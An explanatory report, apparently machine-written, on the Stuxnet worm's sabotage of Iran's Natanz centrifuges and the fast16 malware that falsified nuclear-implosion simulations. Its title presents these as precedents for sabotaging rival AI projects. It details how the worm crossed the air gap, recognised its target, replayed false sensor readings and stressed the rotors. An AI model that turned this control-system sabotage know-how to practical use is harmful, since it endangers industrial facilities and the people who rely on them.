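# Stuxnet and the cyber sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as a precedent for sabotaging rival AI projects

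## What was Stuxnet, and why was it used against Iran?

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s, and a security firm in Belarus found it in 2010. Journalists and most security experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged making it. It was the first publicly known case of code wrecking industrial equipment; earlier attacks had only stolen data or disabled computers. Stuxnet was part of a longer effort to slow Iran's progress toward a possible nuclear weapon. Specialists call such efforts counterproliferation, which means using force, sabotage or pressure to stop or slow another party's acquisition of a dangerous technology. Strategists who now discuss sabotaging a rival state's attempt to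 build very powerful AI have few real cases to draw on, and Stuxnet is among the best documented.

### Enrichment, centrifuges and the computers that run them

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different weight) that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for ordinary power reactor fuel and to about 90% for a bomb. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%.

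To enrich uranium, technicians convert it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder with a rotor that spins at supersonic speed. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, the lighter ones stay nearer the middle, and separate pipes draw off the two streams. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. At the time of the attacks, each cascade at Natanz held 164 centrifuges, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from the journalist Kim Zetter's 2014 book on the worm. Most were IR-1s, an early Iranian model copied from a design bought from the black-market network of the Pakistani nuclear chief Abdul Qadeer Khan. By Zetter's figures, 3,000 IR-1s could produce enough uranium for one weapon in a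 year.

Enriching uranium to the 3.5% uranium-235 used in reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% used in bombs. About one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. For each one, a plant removes about 111 of the other 139 atoms to reach 3.5%, then nearly all of the remaining 28 or so to reach 90%. A country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium can do the remaining enrichment with the same kind of machine.

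A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates valves, motors and other machinery according to a stored program. The PLCs that Stuxnet attacked at Natanz were made by the German company Siemens. Zetter told Congress in July 2025, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), that they collected the temperature, speed and pressure of the centrifuges and the position of the gas valves, and sent those readings to the engineers' monitoring stations. Someone who rewrites the program on such a controller can therefore change both what the machinery does and what the engineers see. Stuxnet tampered first with valves and later with rotor speeds, while replaying recordings of normal operation. The control computers had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet had to cross this "air gap" to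 reach them.

### From the exposure of Natanz to the end of the talks

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political wing of an exiled opposition group, announced at a press conference that Iran had built secret nuclear facilities near Natanz and Arak. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programs, asked Iran to confirm the report. Its director visited on 21 and 22 February 2003, and Iran then declared two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with over 100 casings already in place, and a commercial plant for more than 50,000.

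The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, estimated at the time that the finished commercial plant could make enough material for at least 25 weapons a year. Zetter's figure for the IR-1 works out to about 17, presumably because the machine performed worse than outsiders assumed in 2003. Either number far exceeds what a state would need for a first arsenal.

As Nikou notes in *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran had joined, permitted enrichment. Building the plant did not in itself breach Iran's agreement with the inspectors, but the IAEA did find that Iran had broken its reporting obligations. Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without declaring them, and had processed some of the material at sites it had not declared for the purpose. Iranian officials said the centrifuges would serve a plan for 6,000 megawatts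 of nuclear power within two decades. American officials doubted this because Iran had one power reactor, and its fuel was to come from Russia.

Britain, France and Germany opened negotiations with Iran in June 2003. The United States refused to join them, according to an Associated Press chronology in Talking Points Memo's *TIMELINE*. That October Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, but because "suspension" was vaguely defined, it kept making centrifuge parts and running small conversion experiments, according to NTI's *Iran Nuclear Overview*. The arrangement broke down in mid-2004. That November the Paris Agreement put a suspension back in place for as long as talks with the three European governments lasted.

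They lasted nine months. On 8 August 2005 Iran restarted its plant at Isfahan, which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, and rejected a European offer. The Europeans then halted negotiations. Iran resumed research at Natanz in January 2006, and on 11 April it announced that the pilot plant had enriched uranium for the first time, to about 3.5%. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* records Iran's referral to the UN Security Council in February 2006, a binding demand in July that Iran suspend enrichment, and the first UN sanctions in December.

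Intelligence services disagreed about whether Iran was still trying to build a bomb by then. A US National Intelligence Estimate published in December 2007 judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the autumn of 2003. It also estimated that Iran could technically have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. Israeli and German intelligence believed that the weapons work had restarted in 2005. Natanz mattered either way, because once the plant worked, Iran would only have to make the political decision to build a weapon, enrich the uranium further and construct the device.

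### The options in Washington

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article based on interviews with anonymous officials, gives the fullest account of the American decision. According to the article, George W. Bush had few good options in 2006. Sanctions depended on European allies, who were divided over the cost to their own economies. Bush had also falsely accused Saddam Hussein of rebuilding a nuclear program in Iraq, and had little credibility left to make a public case against Iran. In June, the United States joined China, Russia and three European governments in offering Iran incentives, but in August Iran refused to suspend enrichment.

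Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks wanted Bush to consider an air strike. The administration reviewed its military options several times, each time concluding that bombing would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results. Israel might still have bombed Iran on its own. In 2008 it asked Washington for bunker-busting bombs and raised the idea of flying over Iraq to reach Natanz, according to a New York Times report summarized in CBS News' *Bush Rejected Israeli Plea To Raid Iran*. Bush turned the request down and offered to share more intelligence about covert sabotage.

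For years the CIA had slipped faulty parts and designs into Iran's supply chain, including power supplies rigged to blow up, with little effect. General James Cartwright had set up a small cyber unit inside US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for many of America's nuclear forces. He and intelligence officials made a new proposal, to attack the plant's industrial controllers directly. Expectations were modest, and one participant told Sanger that the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and buy some time.

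Zetter's testimony to Congress says the sabotage was meant to gain time for diplomacy. If enrichment slowed, Iran might come to the negotiating table before it had a weapon within reach. Zetter points to the worm's design, which did small amounts of damage in cycles when it could have tried to destroy everything at once. But gradual damage also helped conceal the sabotage, so the design is weaker evidence of a diplomatic aim than it seems. One participant gave concealment as the reason in a Washington Post report, reprinted by the Portland Press Herald, saying that sudden wholesale destruction "doesn't look like incompetence". Better evidence comes from officials who recalled Barack Obama telling aides that if the operation failed, there would be no time for sanctions and talks to work.

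American officials also wanted to dissuade Israel from launching its own strike on Iran, and they thought Israel would hold back only if it believed the sabotage was working. Several of them told Sanger that the surest way to persuade the Israelis was to involve them in every part of the program. The Americans also needed Israel's deep intelligence on Natanz and the technical skill of Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit.

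### Bush's authorization and Obama's decision to continue

Bush was skeptical but authorized the effort, reportedly under the code name Olympic Games. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic espionage, first needed a map of how the controllers at Natanz connected to the centrifuges. Operators planted a small program called a beacon, which took months to record the layout and send it back. The NSA and Unit 8200 then wrote the worm, and American laboratories tested it on centrifuges of the Khan design that Libya had surrendered when it gave up its own nuclear program in 2003.

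Published accounts differ on when the operation began. Sanger and the Post date the idea to 2006. Zetter's 2026 article in Zero Day, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, reports that in November 2005 someone registered the internet domains that Stuxnet would later use to communicate with its operators. It also reports that in early 2006 Bush saw the results of a sabotage test and approved the operation once it was clear that it could succeed. Sanger describes a similar scene, with the rubble of a centrifuge spread over the conference table in the White House Situation Room, but places it toward the end of Bush's term. Both accounts may be right, since the operation went through several versions and presumably several demonstrations.

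Zetter writes that plans for Stuxnet were under way by August 2005, the month the European talks collapsed. That same month someone compiled fast16, malware that falsified simulations of nuclear explosions and was probably aimed at Iran too. If so, the preparations began before the Security Council had imposed any sanctions. Officials seem to have prepared sabotage alongside the other options and relied on it as those fell short, though they later presented it as a last resort.

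According to Zetter, a Dutch mole installed the worm on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007, and Sanger's sources say that centrifuges began to spin out of control in 2008. The sabotage had not caused wholesale destruction by the time Bush left office. Days before the inauguration in January 2009, Bush met Obama and urged him to preserve two classified programs, Olympic Games and the drone campaign in Pakistan, and Obama kept both. He received updates on the cyberattacks every few weeks and authorized each new step, including some that were riskier than anything tried before. Meanwhile, his administration joined the six-power talks with Iran in full, which Bush had declined to do unless Iran first met the UN's demands.

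In the summer of 2010, Obama's advisers told him the worm had spread beyond Natanz. He asked whether to stop the attacks and decided to continue them. He regarded them as his best hope of disrupting Iran's enrichment program, short of sanctions that significantly cut the country's oil revenue.

### Who made it

The evidence that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet is strong, but almost none of it is official. It comes mainly from unnamed people. Sanger spent 18 months interviewing current and former American, European and Israeli officials. On the day his story ran, officials speaking anonymously to the Post confirmed it and added that Cartwright supplied the vision, the NSA under Keith Alexander did the technical work, and the CIA provided its authority for covert operations. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (2012), in *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel*, immediately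 noted that the story relied on non-attributed interviews, though he also called the attribution credible. The same officials may have talked to both Sanger and the Post, so the two reports don't quite count as separate confirmations.

In January 2024, a Dutch newspaper investigation named the man who carried the malware into Natanz in 2007 as Erik van Sabben, an engineer then working in Dubai and ostensibly for the Dutch intelligence service (Cyber Daily, *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent*, 2024). The Dutch government apparently did not know about the mission. Wim Voermans, a constitutional lawyer at Leiden University, said it could have brought the Netherlands into direct conflict with Iran, and noted that the parliamentary committee that oversees secret operations had heard nothing about it (Leiden University, 2024).

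Stuxnet's code suggests what kind of organization wrote it, but not which one. Carey Nachenberg, a Symantec executive, said it was 50 times the size of a typical worm. The investigators who took it apart reached no conclusion about who was responsible, but they could see that the attackers knew the Siemens software thoroughly. Zetter adds that the attackers must also have understood the centrifuges' materials and the behavior of uranium gas, and that they built a makeshift cascade to test their work. Few organizations could do that. The United States had the Libyan centrifuges, and an earlier New York Times report, summarized in Schneier on Security's *More Stuxnet News*, claimed that Israel had run nearly identical centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear complex to test the worm.

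Officials speaking on the record have hinted at who was behind Stuxnet but have not confirmed it. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA under Bush, called Stuxnet the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction and said that "somebody crossed the Rubicon", without saying who. Senior Israeli officials did little to deflect suspicion, the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. The White House declined to comment on the 2012 stories, and its spokesman defended the secrecy of classified information in general terms but did not deny them. As late as July 2025, the chairman of the House hearing on Stuxnet described what the worm had done to Iran without mentioning who sent it. According to Sanger's account, Obama feared that any admission would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks, which may be one reason for the silence.

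### Timeline, 2002 to 2010

The diplomatic dates below are public record. Those for the sabotage operation come from journalists' reporting and from analysis of the code.

- **August 2002:** An Iranian opposition group reveals the site at Natanz.
- **February 2003:** IAEA inspectors visit, and Iran declares its two enrichment plants there.
- **November 2004:** Iran suspends enrichment work under the Paris Agreement.
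- **August 2005:** Iran restarts uranium conversion at Isfahan, and the European talks collapse.
- **November 2005:** Someone registers the internet domains that Stuxnet will later use.
- **Early 2006:** Bush sees the results of a sabotage test and authorizes the operation. In April Iran announces its first enriched uranium.
- **Autumn 2007:** A Dutch agent installs the worm on machines in Iran.
- **January 2009:** Obama takes office and keeps the program going.
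- **June 2009:** The attackers release a new version, which targets the speed of the centrifuges.
- **June to September 2010:** The Belarusian firm finds the worm on crashing computers in Iran. On 16 September a security expert identifies it as an attack on an Iranian nuclear site, probably Natanz.

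## How did Stuxnet damage centrifuges while operators saw nothing wrong?

The Siemens controllers at Natanz both ran the centrifuges and supplied the readings on the operators' screens, so Stuxnet could damage the centrifuges while the screens kept showing normal values. The 2007 version shut valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges, and the 2009 version changed how fast they spun. Early accounts mostly described the speed attack because researchers found the 2009 version first, and its developers had disabled the valve attack in it. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner judged the valve attack to be about ten times as complex as the speed attack.

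### Getting past the air gap

The 2007 version could not spread far by itself. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security firm Symantec, found that the worm spread only inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program controllers. When someone plugged a USB stick into an infected computer, the worm copied itself into any Step 7 project on the stick, then infected the next computer on which an engineer opened that project. The attackers therefore had to get the first copy to a person or a computer that already worked on the plant's controllers.

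The only detailed account of how they did so comes from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, which has changed it once. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarizes the first version, in which an agent of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD infiltrated the complex and released the virus. At the time, de Volkskrant believed the agent was an Iranian engineer. After two more years of work, including interviews with 19 people from the Dutch services, it named Erik van Sabben instead. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), the AIVD had recruited him in 2005. He did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there.

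It is less clear what van Sabben carried. One source told the newspaper that the malware was on a water pump he installed, while earlier reports had mentioned a USB stick. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* quotes Langner's reply that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". The recovered 2007 version supports him, since it needed a computer running the Siemens software. The pump may only have been van Sabben's reason for being there. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament, the interior minister cited a legal duty of secrecy and declined to discuss any Dutch involvement.

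Once Stuxnet was inside, the attackers could not control it during an attack, so they had to write every decision about where and when to strike into the code beforehand. They could still send it updates. Infected computers with internet access could fetch these from servers disguised as those of an advertising agency named Media Suffix. Behind the air gap, copies of the worm passed updates to each other over the local network, so a single new USB stick could update them all.

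The 2009 version relied much less on a courier. It spread through USB sticks and local networks to Windows computers, whether or not they had the Siemens software. Later releases exploited several zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and used stolen digital certificates to make the worm look like legitimate driver software. The attackers could now infect the computers of people who had business at Natanz and wait for one of them to bring the worm in. Outside contractors may have carried it. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggested that the plant's own staff may have brought it in unknowingly from infected personal computers.

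The condensed edition of The Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge* gives two possible reasons for the worm's new ability to spread. Langner suspected that the attackers had lost their direct route to authorized engineers. He also thought it possible that a different company had installed the speed controls and that the attackers had no access to its staff. Van Sabben's death might fit the first explanation, but sources disagree on when he died. DutchNews.nl places his death two years after the sabotage, which would mean 2009, while SecurityWeek places it two weeks after. Nobody has shown that the operation depended on him after 2007. The new ability to spread also took the worm far outside the plant.

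### Recognizing the plant

Stuxnet left most of the computers it infected unharmed, because it released its payload only on equipment that matched its target. The 2007 version identified Natanz by reading the labels engineers had given valves and sensors in their Step 7 projects. A valve labeled PV-A21-8-160, for instance, belonged to centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21, a block of 18 cascades. The code checked for modules numbered A21 to A28, cascades of up to 164 centrifuges, and 15 stages in each cascade, with a set number of centrifuges per stage. It scored every cascade it found and selected the top six. It repeated the checks whenever engineers loaded a new program onto the controller.

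The number 164 helped Langner identify the target. In late 2010 he was still considering two possible targets for the valve code, the centrifuges and a steam turbine at Iran's Bushehr power plant. While rereading a report on Iranian centrifuges, he noticed that a cascade held 164 of them. The Langner Group explained at the time that the code operated on an array of six times 164 inputs.

The 2009 version looked for hardware instead. It needed a smaller Siemens controller, a particular communications module, and frequency converters, the power supplies that set the speed of a motor. Symantec's *Stuxnet breakthrough* reported that the converters had to come from one of two makers, in Finland and Tehran. The worm also required at least 33 of them. Albright and his co-authors could find no confirmation that Natanz used either make, which leaves a gap in the evidence tying this code to the plant.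 Iran had not declared its converters to the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors did not know which ones Natanz had. But the speeds written into the code match the IR-1 so closely that the attackers probably knew more about the plant than the inspectors did.

Even on the right controller, the valve attack waited until a single cascade had run for more than 35 days, or all the cascades had run for a combined 297 days, according to Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*. The valves also had to be still, and most of the pressures had to be within an expected range. Presumably the attackers wanted a cascade in steady operation because the worm was about to record its readings and present them as normal.

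### The valve attack

The IR-1 broke so often that Iran designed its plant to tolerate the failures. Each centrifuge had three fast shut-off valves. When a sensor picked up dangerous vibration, the cascade protection system closed the valves to isolate the machine, and technicians could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. Isolated centrifuges appeared as grey dots among green ones on the control-room screens. An official press photograph of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 shows two grey dots.

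This arrangement created a new problem because the centrifuges in a stage share pipes. When several drop out, gas pressure rises in the others. Iran therefore gave every stage a relief valve, which opened when the pressure got too high and let the excess gas into a dump system. Langner thinks the designers of the original Pakistani plant never needed such valves, because their centrifuges failed far less often.

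The attackers turned the protection system against the machines it protected. Siemens S7-417 controllers ran it, each handling the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Stuxnet's code inserted itself between the controller's proper program and the equipment. Most of the time it passed signals through unchanged in both directions. In an attack, events went roughly as follows:

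1. The worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. The control room saw these old values, and so did the controller's own program and any software alarms.
2. It closed the shut-off valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each selected cascade. These included every machine at the two ends, where enriched and depleted gas leave. It left the feed stage open, where fresh gas comes in, so gas kept arriving and could not get out.
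3. It kept the relief valves shut. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that it did so by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the devices controlling the relief valves read any pressure as normal.
4. It stopped when the pressure near the feed stage reached five times the expected value, or after about two hours. It then opened most of the remaining valves, which probably emptied the cascade into the dump system, and kept up the false readings for about ten minutes more before resetting itself for the next round.

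Kim Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the worm recorded for 30 days before it struck. McDonald and colleagues, whose account is based directly on the code, say it spent the 30 days waiting for steady operation, then took 21 snapshots one second apart. Analysts of the code also disagreed about one group of valves. Symantec read them as shut-offs between stages, while the Langner Group used footage of a Natanz control screen to argue that the first fifteen were the relief valves.

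High pressure threatens a centrifuge because uranium hexafluoride gas solidifies if it is compressed enough. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates the normal pressure at an IR-1's rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr, compared with 760 torr for ordinary air. Near room temperature the gas solidifies at about 130 torr, and five times the normal pressure is 100 to 150 torr. A solid crust would then form on the inside of the rotor. If the crust were uneven, the rotor would wobble and could wreck its bearings or hit the casing.

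The institute estimated that one run could destroy up to 30 of the centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18%. If the feed stage also failed, the run could destroy all 54 machines left open. The 110 isolated machines might also be damaged, since the gas trapped inside them would keep circulating and heating up.

Langner doubts that the attackers wanted the gas to solidify, because that would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once, and Iranian engineers would have worked out the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. He infers from the code's close monitoring of pressures and the state of the centrifuges that it was meant to stop in time. He thinks the aim was to strain the rotors so that they failed early, often well after the attack had ended. But a limit of five times normal pressure is so near the calculated threshold that the same code could have worn down centrifuges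 in one cascade and wrecked them in another. Nobody outside Iran and the operation knows which happened, or whether the valve attack worked at all.

### The speed attack

The 2009 version attacked the centrifuges' motors. A Siemens S7-315 controller ran the 164 motors of one cascade through their frequency converters. In the sequence that Symantec decoded and Albright and colleagues describe, the worm first commanded the centrifuges to speed up from their normal 1,064 Hz (1,064 turns a second) to as much as 1,410 Hz, in an attack lasting 15 minutes. After about 27 days, it commanded them to slow toward 2 Hz in a 50-minute attack, then return to 1,064 Hz. The cycle began again another 27 days later.

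Other published figures mostly agree. The Langner Group gives a peak speed of 84,600 revolutions per minute (1,410 Hz) and a minimum of 120 (2 Hz). It gives the normal speed as 63,000 revolutions per minute (1,050 Hz), a figure from A. Q. Khan's 2004 confession. Zetter's testimony gives a peak of 1,400 Hz, probably rounded, and a gap of 13 days between the fast and slow attacks. The 27-day figure fits better with Langner's finding that the attack ran about once a month.

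A modest increase in speed puts a rotor under much greater strain. In a thin spinning tube, the stress in the wall is the density of the material times the square of the wall's speed:

stress = density × (wall speed)²

The stress on a rotor's wall rises with the square of its speed, so going from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz, an increase of about a third, raises the stress by about 76%. The wall of an IR-1 would go from 334 to 443 meters per second, and its aluminum tubes can withstand only about 440 to 450.

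The rotors may never have reached that speed. The code set the Finnish converters to speed up by 0.3525 Hz each second, which adds only about 317 Hz in 15 minutes. A rotor starting at 1,064 Hz would reach 1,381 Hz, and the stress on it would rise by 68%. Iran often ran its centrifuges at about 1,007 Hz to reduce breakage, and those would have peaked at 1,324 Hz. Albright and his co-authors thought these speeds might still break the rotors by taking them through a resonance, a speed at which a rotor starts to bend and shake.

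It is also uncertain how far the slow attack slowed the centrifuges. Langner describes them coming almost to a standstill and passing through several resonances while slowing down and again while speeding up, any of which could break them. Albright and his co-authors calculated that the slowdown might be so gradual that the machines would lose less than 200 Hz before the attack ended. Zetter testified that separated isotopes mix again when the rotor slows, so Iran would also have ended up with a smaller amount of enriched uranium than it expected, at a lower enrichment.

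According to the Langner Group, the second version of Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour during its speed attack. That program updates the speed values in the controller's memory, which any display reads, so the display would have kept showing the last speed before the attack. This looked normal because a centrifuge usually spins at a constant speed. The worm also switched off the warnings that the frequency converters would otherwise have given. Many accounts, including Zetter's, say instead that the second version replayed recorded data, as the first did. The Langner Group calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Langner's explanation is more convincing because he worked from the code and found that the replay routine could not have run on the smaller controller.

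Both versions hid their code on the controllers. If engineers inspected the program on a controller, Stuxnet removed its own code from what they saw, and if they erased the program and loaded a fresh copy, Stuxnet infected that copy as it loaded. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) called this the first rootkit for a PLC. A rootkit is software that conceals other malicious software.

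Stuxnet hid the sabotage on the operators' screens and in the code, but it could not hide everything happening in the plant. Iranian engineers knew that centrifuges were breaking, and were used to it, but could not find the cause. Anyone in the cascade hall without ear protection might have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again. The worm may have synchronized as many as six cascades, which would have made the change even louder.

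### Why the damage was gradual

The attackers damaged centrifuges slowly, both to avoid detection and because Iran had spares. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, according to The Langner Group. Pakistan had lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still got the bomb. Destroying many of Iran's centrifuges at once would have ended the operation, and Iran could have replaced them. Langner estimated that the slow damage set Iran back about as far as mass destruction would have, while also making its engineers doubt their own competence.

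The speed attack left the cascade protection system running, so when a rotor broke, the safety valves isolated that centrifuge and protected its neighbors. The attackers already had code to disable that system but did not use it. At the end of 2010, The Langner Group concluded that the design ruled out "one simultaneous big bang". Albright and his co-authors also saw the month-long pauses as a possible sign that the goal was disruption rather than quick destruction.

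The Institute for Science and International Security later described the second attack as destroying most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit. That could still be consistent with gradual damage if "gradual" refers to the plant as a whole, since a cascade could lose most of its machines quickly while thousands of centrifuges elsewhere in the plant kept spinning.

### Why the attackers gave up the stealthier version

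The early version was very hard to notice. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. To an analyst, it would have looked like a legitimate, or at worst pirated, Siemens project with its copyright notice missing. The next version carried several Windows exploits that would have drawn any antivirus researcher's attention.

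The attackers seem to have planned the change. They had programmed the old version to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, and the main file of the earliest known replacement dates from 22 June 2009. McDonald and colleagues infer that the valve attack had not fully met its makers' goals, and the Institute for Science and International Security concludes that the attackers wanted to destroy more centrifuges than it could. Langner considered the valve attack so over-engineered that a small oversight could have left it with no effect, or crashed the controller and alerted the Iranians.

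Langner also suspects that new people took charge, with a "center of gravity in Maryland", where the NSA has its headquarters. They would have cared less about discovery, and may even have seen some benefit in showing the world what American cyberweapons could do, though he says nobody knows whether the exposure was intentional. There is some support for a change of team, because Symantec's analysts found that the two versions came from code bases different enough to suggest different developers. There is much less evidence that anyone welcomed exposure, since the worm's escape led Obama to ask whether to stop the operation. A wish for more damage and the need to get in without a courier would be enough to explain the noisier version.

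### What the attackers had to know

Stolen passwords and Windows flaws would have got an intruder onto the computers at Natanz and no further. To damage centrifuges without showing it, the attackers also needed:

- the plant's drawings or something equivalent, including the number of centrifuges in each stage and the labels on individual valves and sensors
- the makes, models and settings of its controllers and frequency converters
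- the way its safety systems reacted to vibration and high pressure
- the speeds and pressures that an IR-1 rotor could withstand, and the behavior of uranium hexafluoride inside it
- a place to try the attack on real centrifuges before using it.

The code showed a detailed knowledge of the plant that impressed Langner and others who took it apart. The valve attack handled certain pressure sensors separately, and the code numbered them 16 to 21, as the plant did. Some of this knowledge came from the NSA's beacon. Zetter says the test centrifuges matched Iran's in material as well as design. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the same U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2025 that Stuxnet had combined the expertise of software developers and cyber operators with that of engineers and plant operators.

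The work took years. The first known copy surfaced two years after the worm's internet domains were registered, and the speed attack appeared more than a year and a half after that. Researchers have never recovered some other versions. The cost is much less certain. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, reportedly told one of de Volkskrant's sources that development had cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. Two experienced malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, told SecurityWeek they doubted that figure.

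The knowledge could also go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and according to Langner's analysis, either change would have made the valve attack useless.

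## How did the fast16 malware falsify nuclear weapons calculations?

Fast16, malware that dates from 2005, changed the results of computer simulations of nuclear explosions so that weapons engineers would draw wrong conclusions from them. It damaged no machinery, so the false results were the entire sabotage. Stuxnet, by contrast, sent false readings to the control room at Natanz to hide the damage it was doing to centrifuges. Both were data-integrity attacks, which make a system report or compute false values while it appears to work normally.

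### From a leaked list to an explanation

In April 2017 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One file listed the names of drivers, low-level programs that Windows loads to run disks and other hardware. NSA operators who found one of these drivers on a computer they had broken into could use the list to check whether it belonged to a friendly intelligence service or they should withdraw. The note beside the fast16 driver read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

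That October someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the American security firm SentinelOne found it in 2019, according to Zetter's article in Zero Day. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) reports that the firm was looking for the earliest advanced malware built around Lua, a small scripting language that the makers of several elaborate spying tools had used. One ordinary-looking Windows program contained a Lua engine and a leftover file path that included the name fast16, which connected the program to the leaked list.

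Zetter writes that Guerrero-Saade failed for years to decipher the code, until he and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher working for SentinelOne, turned to AI. SentinelOne's later account, reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, describes a smaller role for AI. Five leading models working alone mistook fast16 for a rootkit, as most human analysts did at first, and got no further. Kamluk's own analysis took three weeks, but a less experienced analyst assisted by two of the models could do the same work in eight to ten hours.

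The researchers presented the case in April 2026. Their abstract, *Cyber-Paleontology in the Age of AI* (Black Hat Asia, 2026), says the case was a good test of AI because the models had no earlier write-ups to rely on. SentinelOne then built an eight-stage benchmark from the investigation. According to SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), two of six model families completed it, both with errors.

In April the researchers knew that fast16 corrupted high-precision calculations, but not which ones. Its search patterns matched parts of three engineering programs: LS-DYNA, an American program for simulating crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese one for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese one for modeling water. Within days an independent analysis, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, showed that the code left low values unchanged, reduced middle values linearly, and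 held high values at a fixed level. The code contained constants such as 60, 48 and 19, in a unit the analyst could not identify. The analyst guessed that fast16 falsified the strength of some material, but doubted that anyone would know for sure.

Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May, identified the quantity as density. It gives the numbers 60 and 48 in grams per cubic centimeter, and 19 is about the density of ordinary uranium metal. Symantec named the targets as LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN. SentinelOne later concluded that the malware had matched PKPM and MOHID by accident, because its search patterns were loose enough to pick up generic code in those programs, which it changed only haphazardly.

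### What the malware changed

In an implosion bomb, high explosives surround a uranium core and squeeze it. The denser the uranium, the more likely a neutron is to hit a nucleus and split it, which releases more neutrons. With enough compression the core becomes supercritical, meaning the chain reaction grows until the bomb explodes. A simulation calculates how the pressure builds and how the material moves in response, in tiny time steps. It uses equations of state, formulas that relate a material's pressure to its density.

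The fast16 driver loaded when Windows started and inspected programs as the computer read them from disk. It compared their code with 101 patterns. When it recognized one of its targets, it altered the copy in the computer's memory. The altered program still gave correct results for nearly everything, because the added code checked several conditions first:

- The simulation had to use one of a few equations of state, nearly all of them specific to high explosives.
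- A certain value in the simulation, which Symantec does not identify, had to reach five times its starting level.
- The density of the simulated material had to pass 30 g/cm³, about 1.6 times that of uranium at rest. According to Symantec, uranium can reach that density only under the shock of an implosion.

An engineer who tested the software on a car crash or a steel plate would therefore have found nothing wrong.

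In the LS-DYNA version, the code then reduced the calculated stresses, which represent the pressure in the uranium. The fraction it let through fell in a straight line, from 100% at 30 g/cm³ to 1% at 60:

fraction of true value = 1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) / 30

At 31 g/cm³ this gives 0.967, so the program reported about 97% of the true value. At 33 g/cm³ it reported about 90%, and each further gram per cubic centimeter took off another 3.3 percentage points. The simulation did not have to come near 60 g/cm³ for its results to be falsified, since that figure only set the slope of the line.

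For AUTODYN, the attackers wrote four slopes, apparently for different versions of the program. The table shows the same calculation for each, using Symantec's end points.

| Program | End point of the line | Reported at 31 g/cm³ | Reported at 33 g/cm³ | Error passes 5% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 1% at 60 g/cm³ | 97% | 90% | 31.5 g/cm³ |
| AUTODYN | 42% at 60 g/cm³ | 98% | 94% | 32.6 g/cm³ |
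| AUTODYN | 8% at 48 g/cm³ | 95% | 85% | 31.0 g/cm³ |
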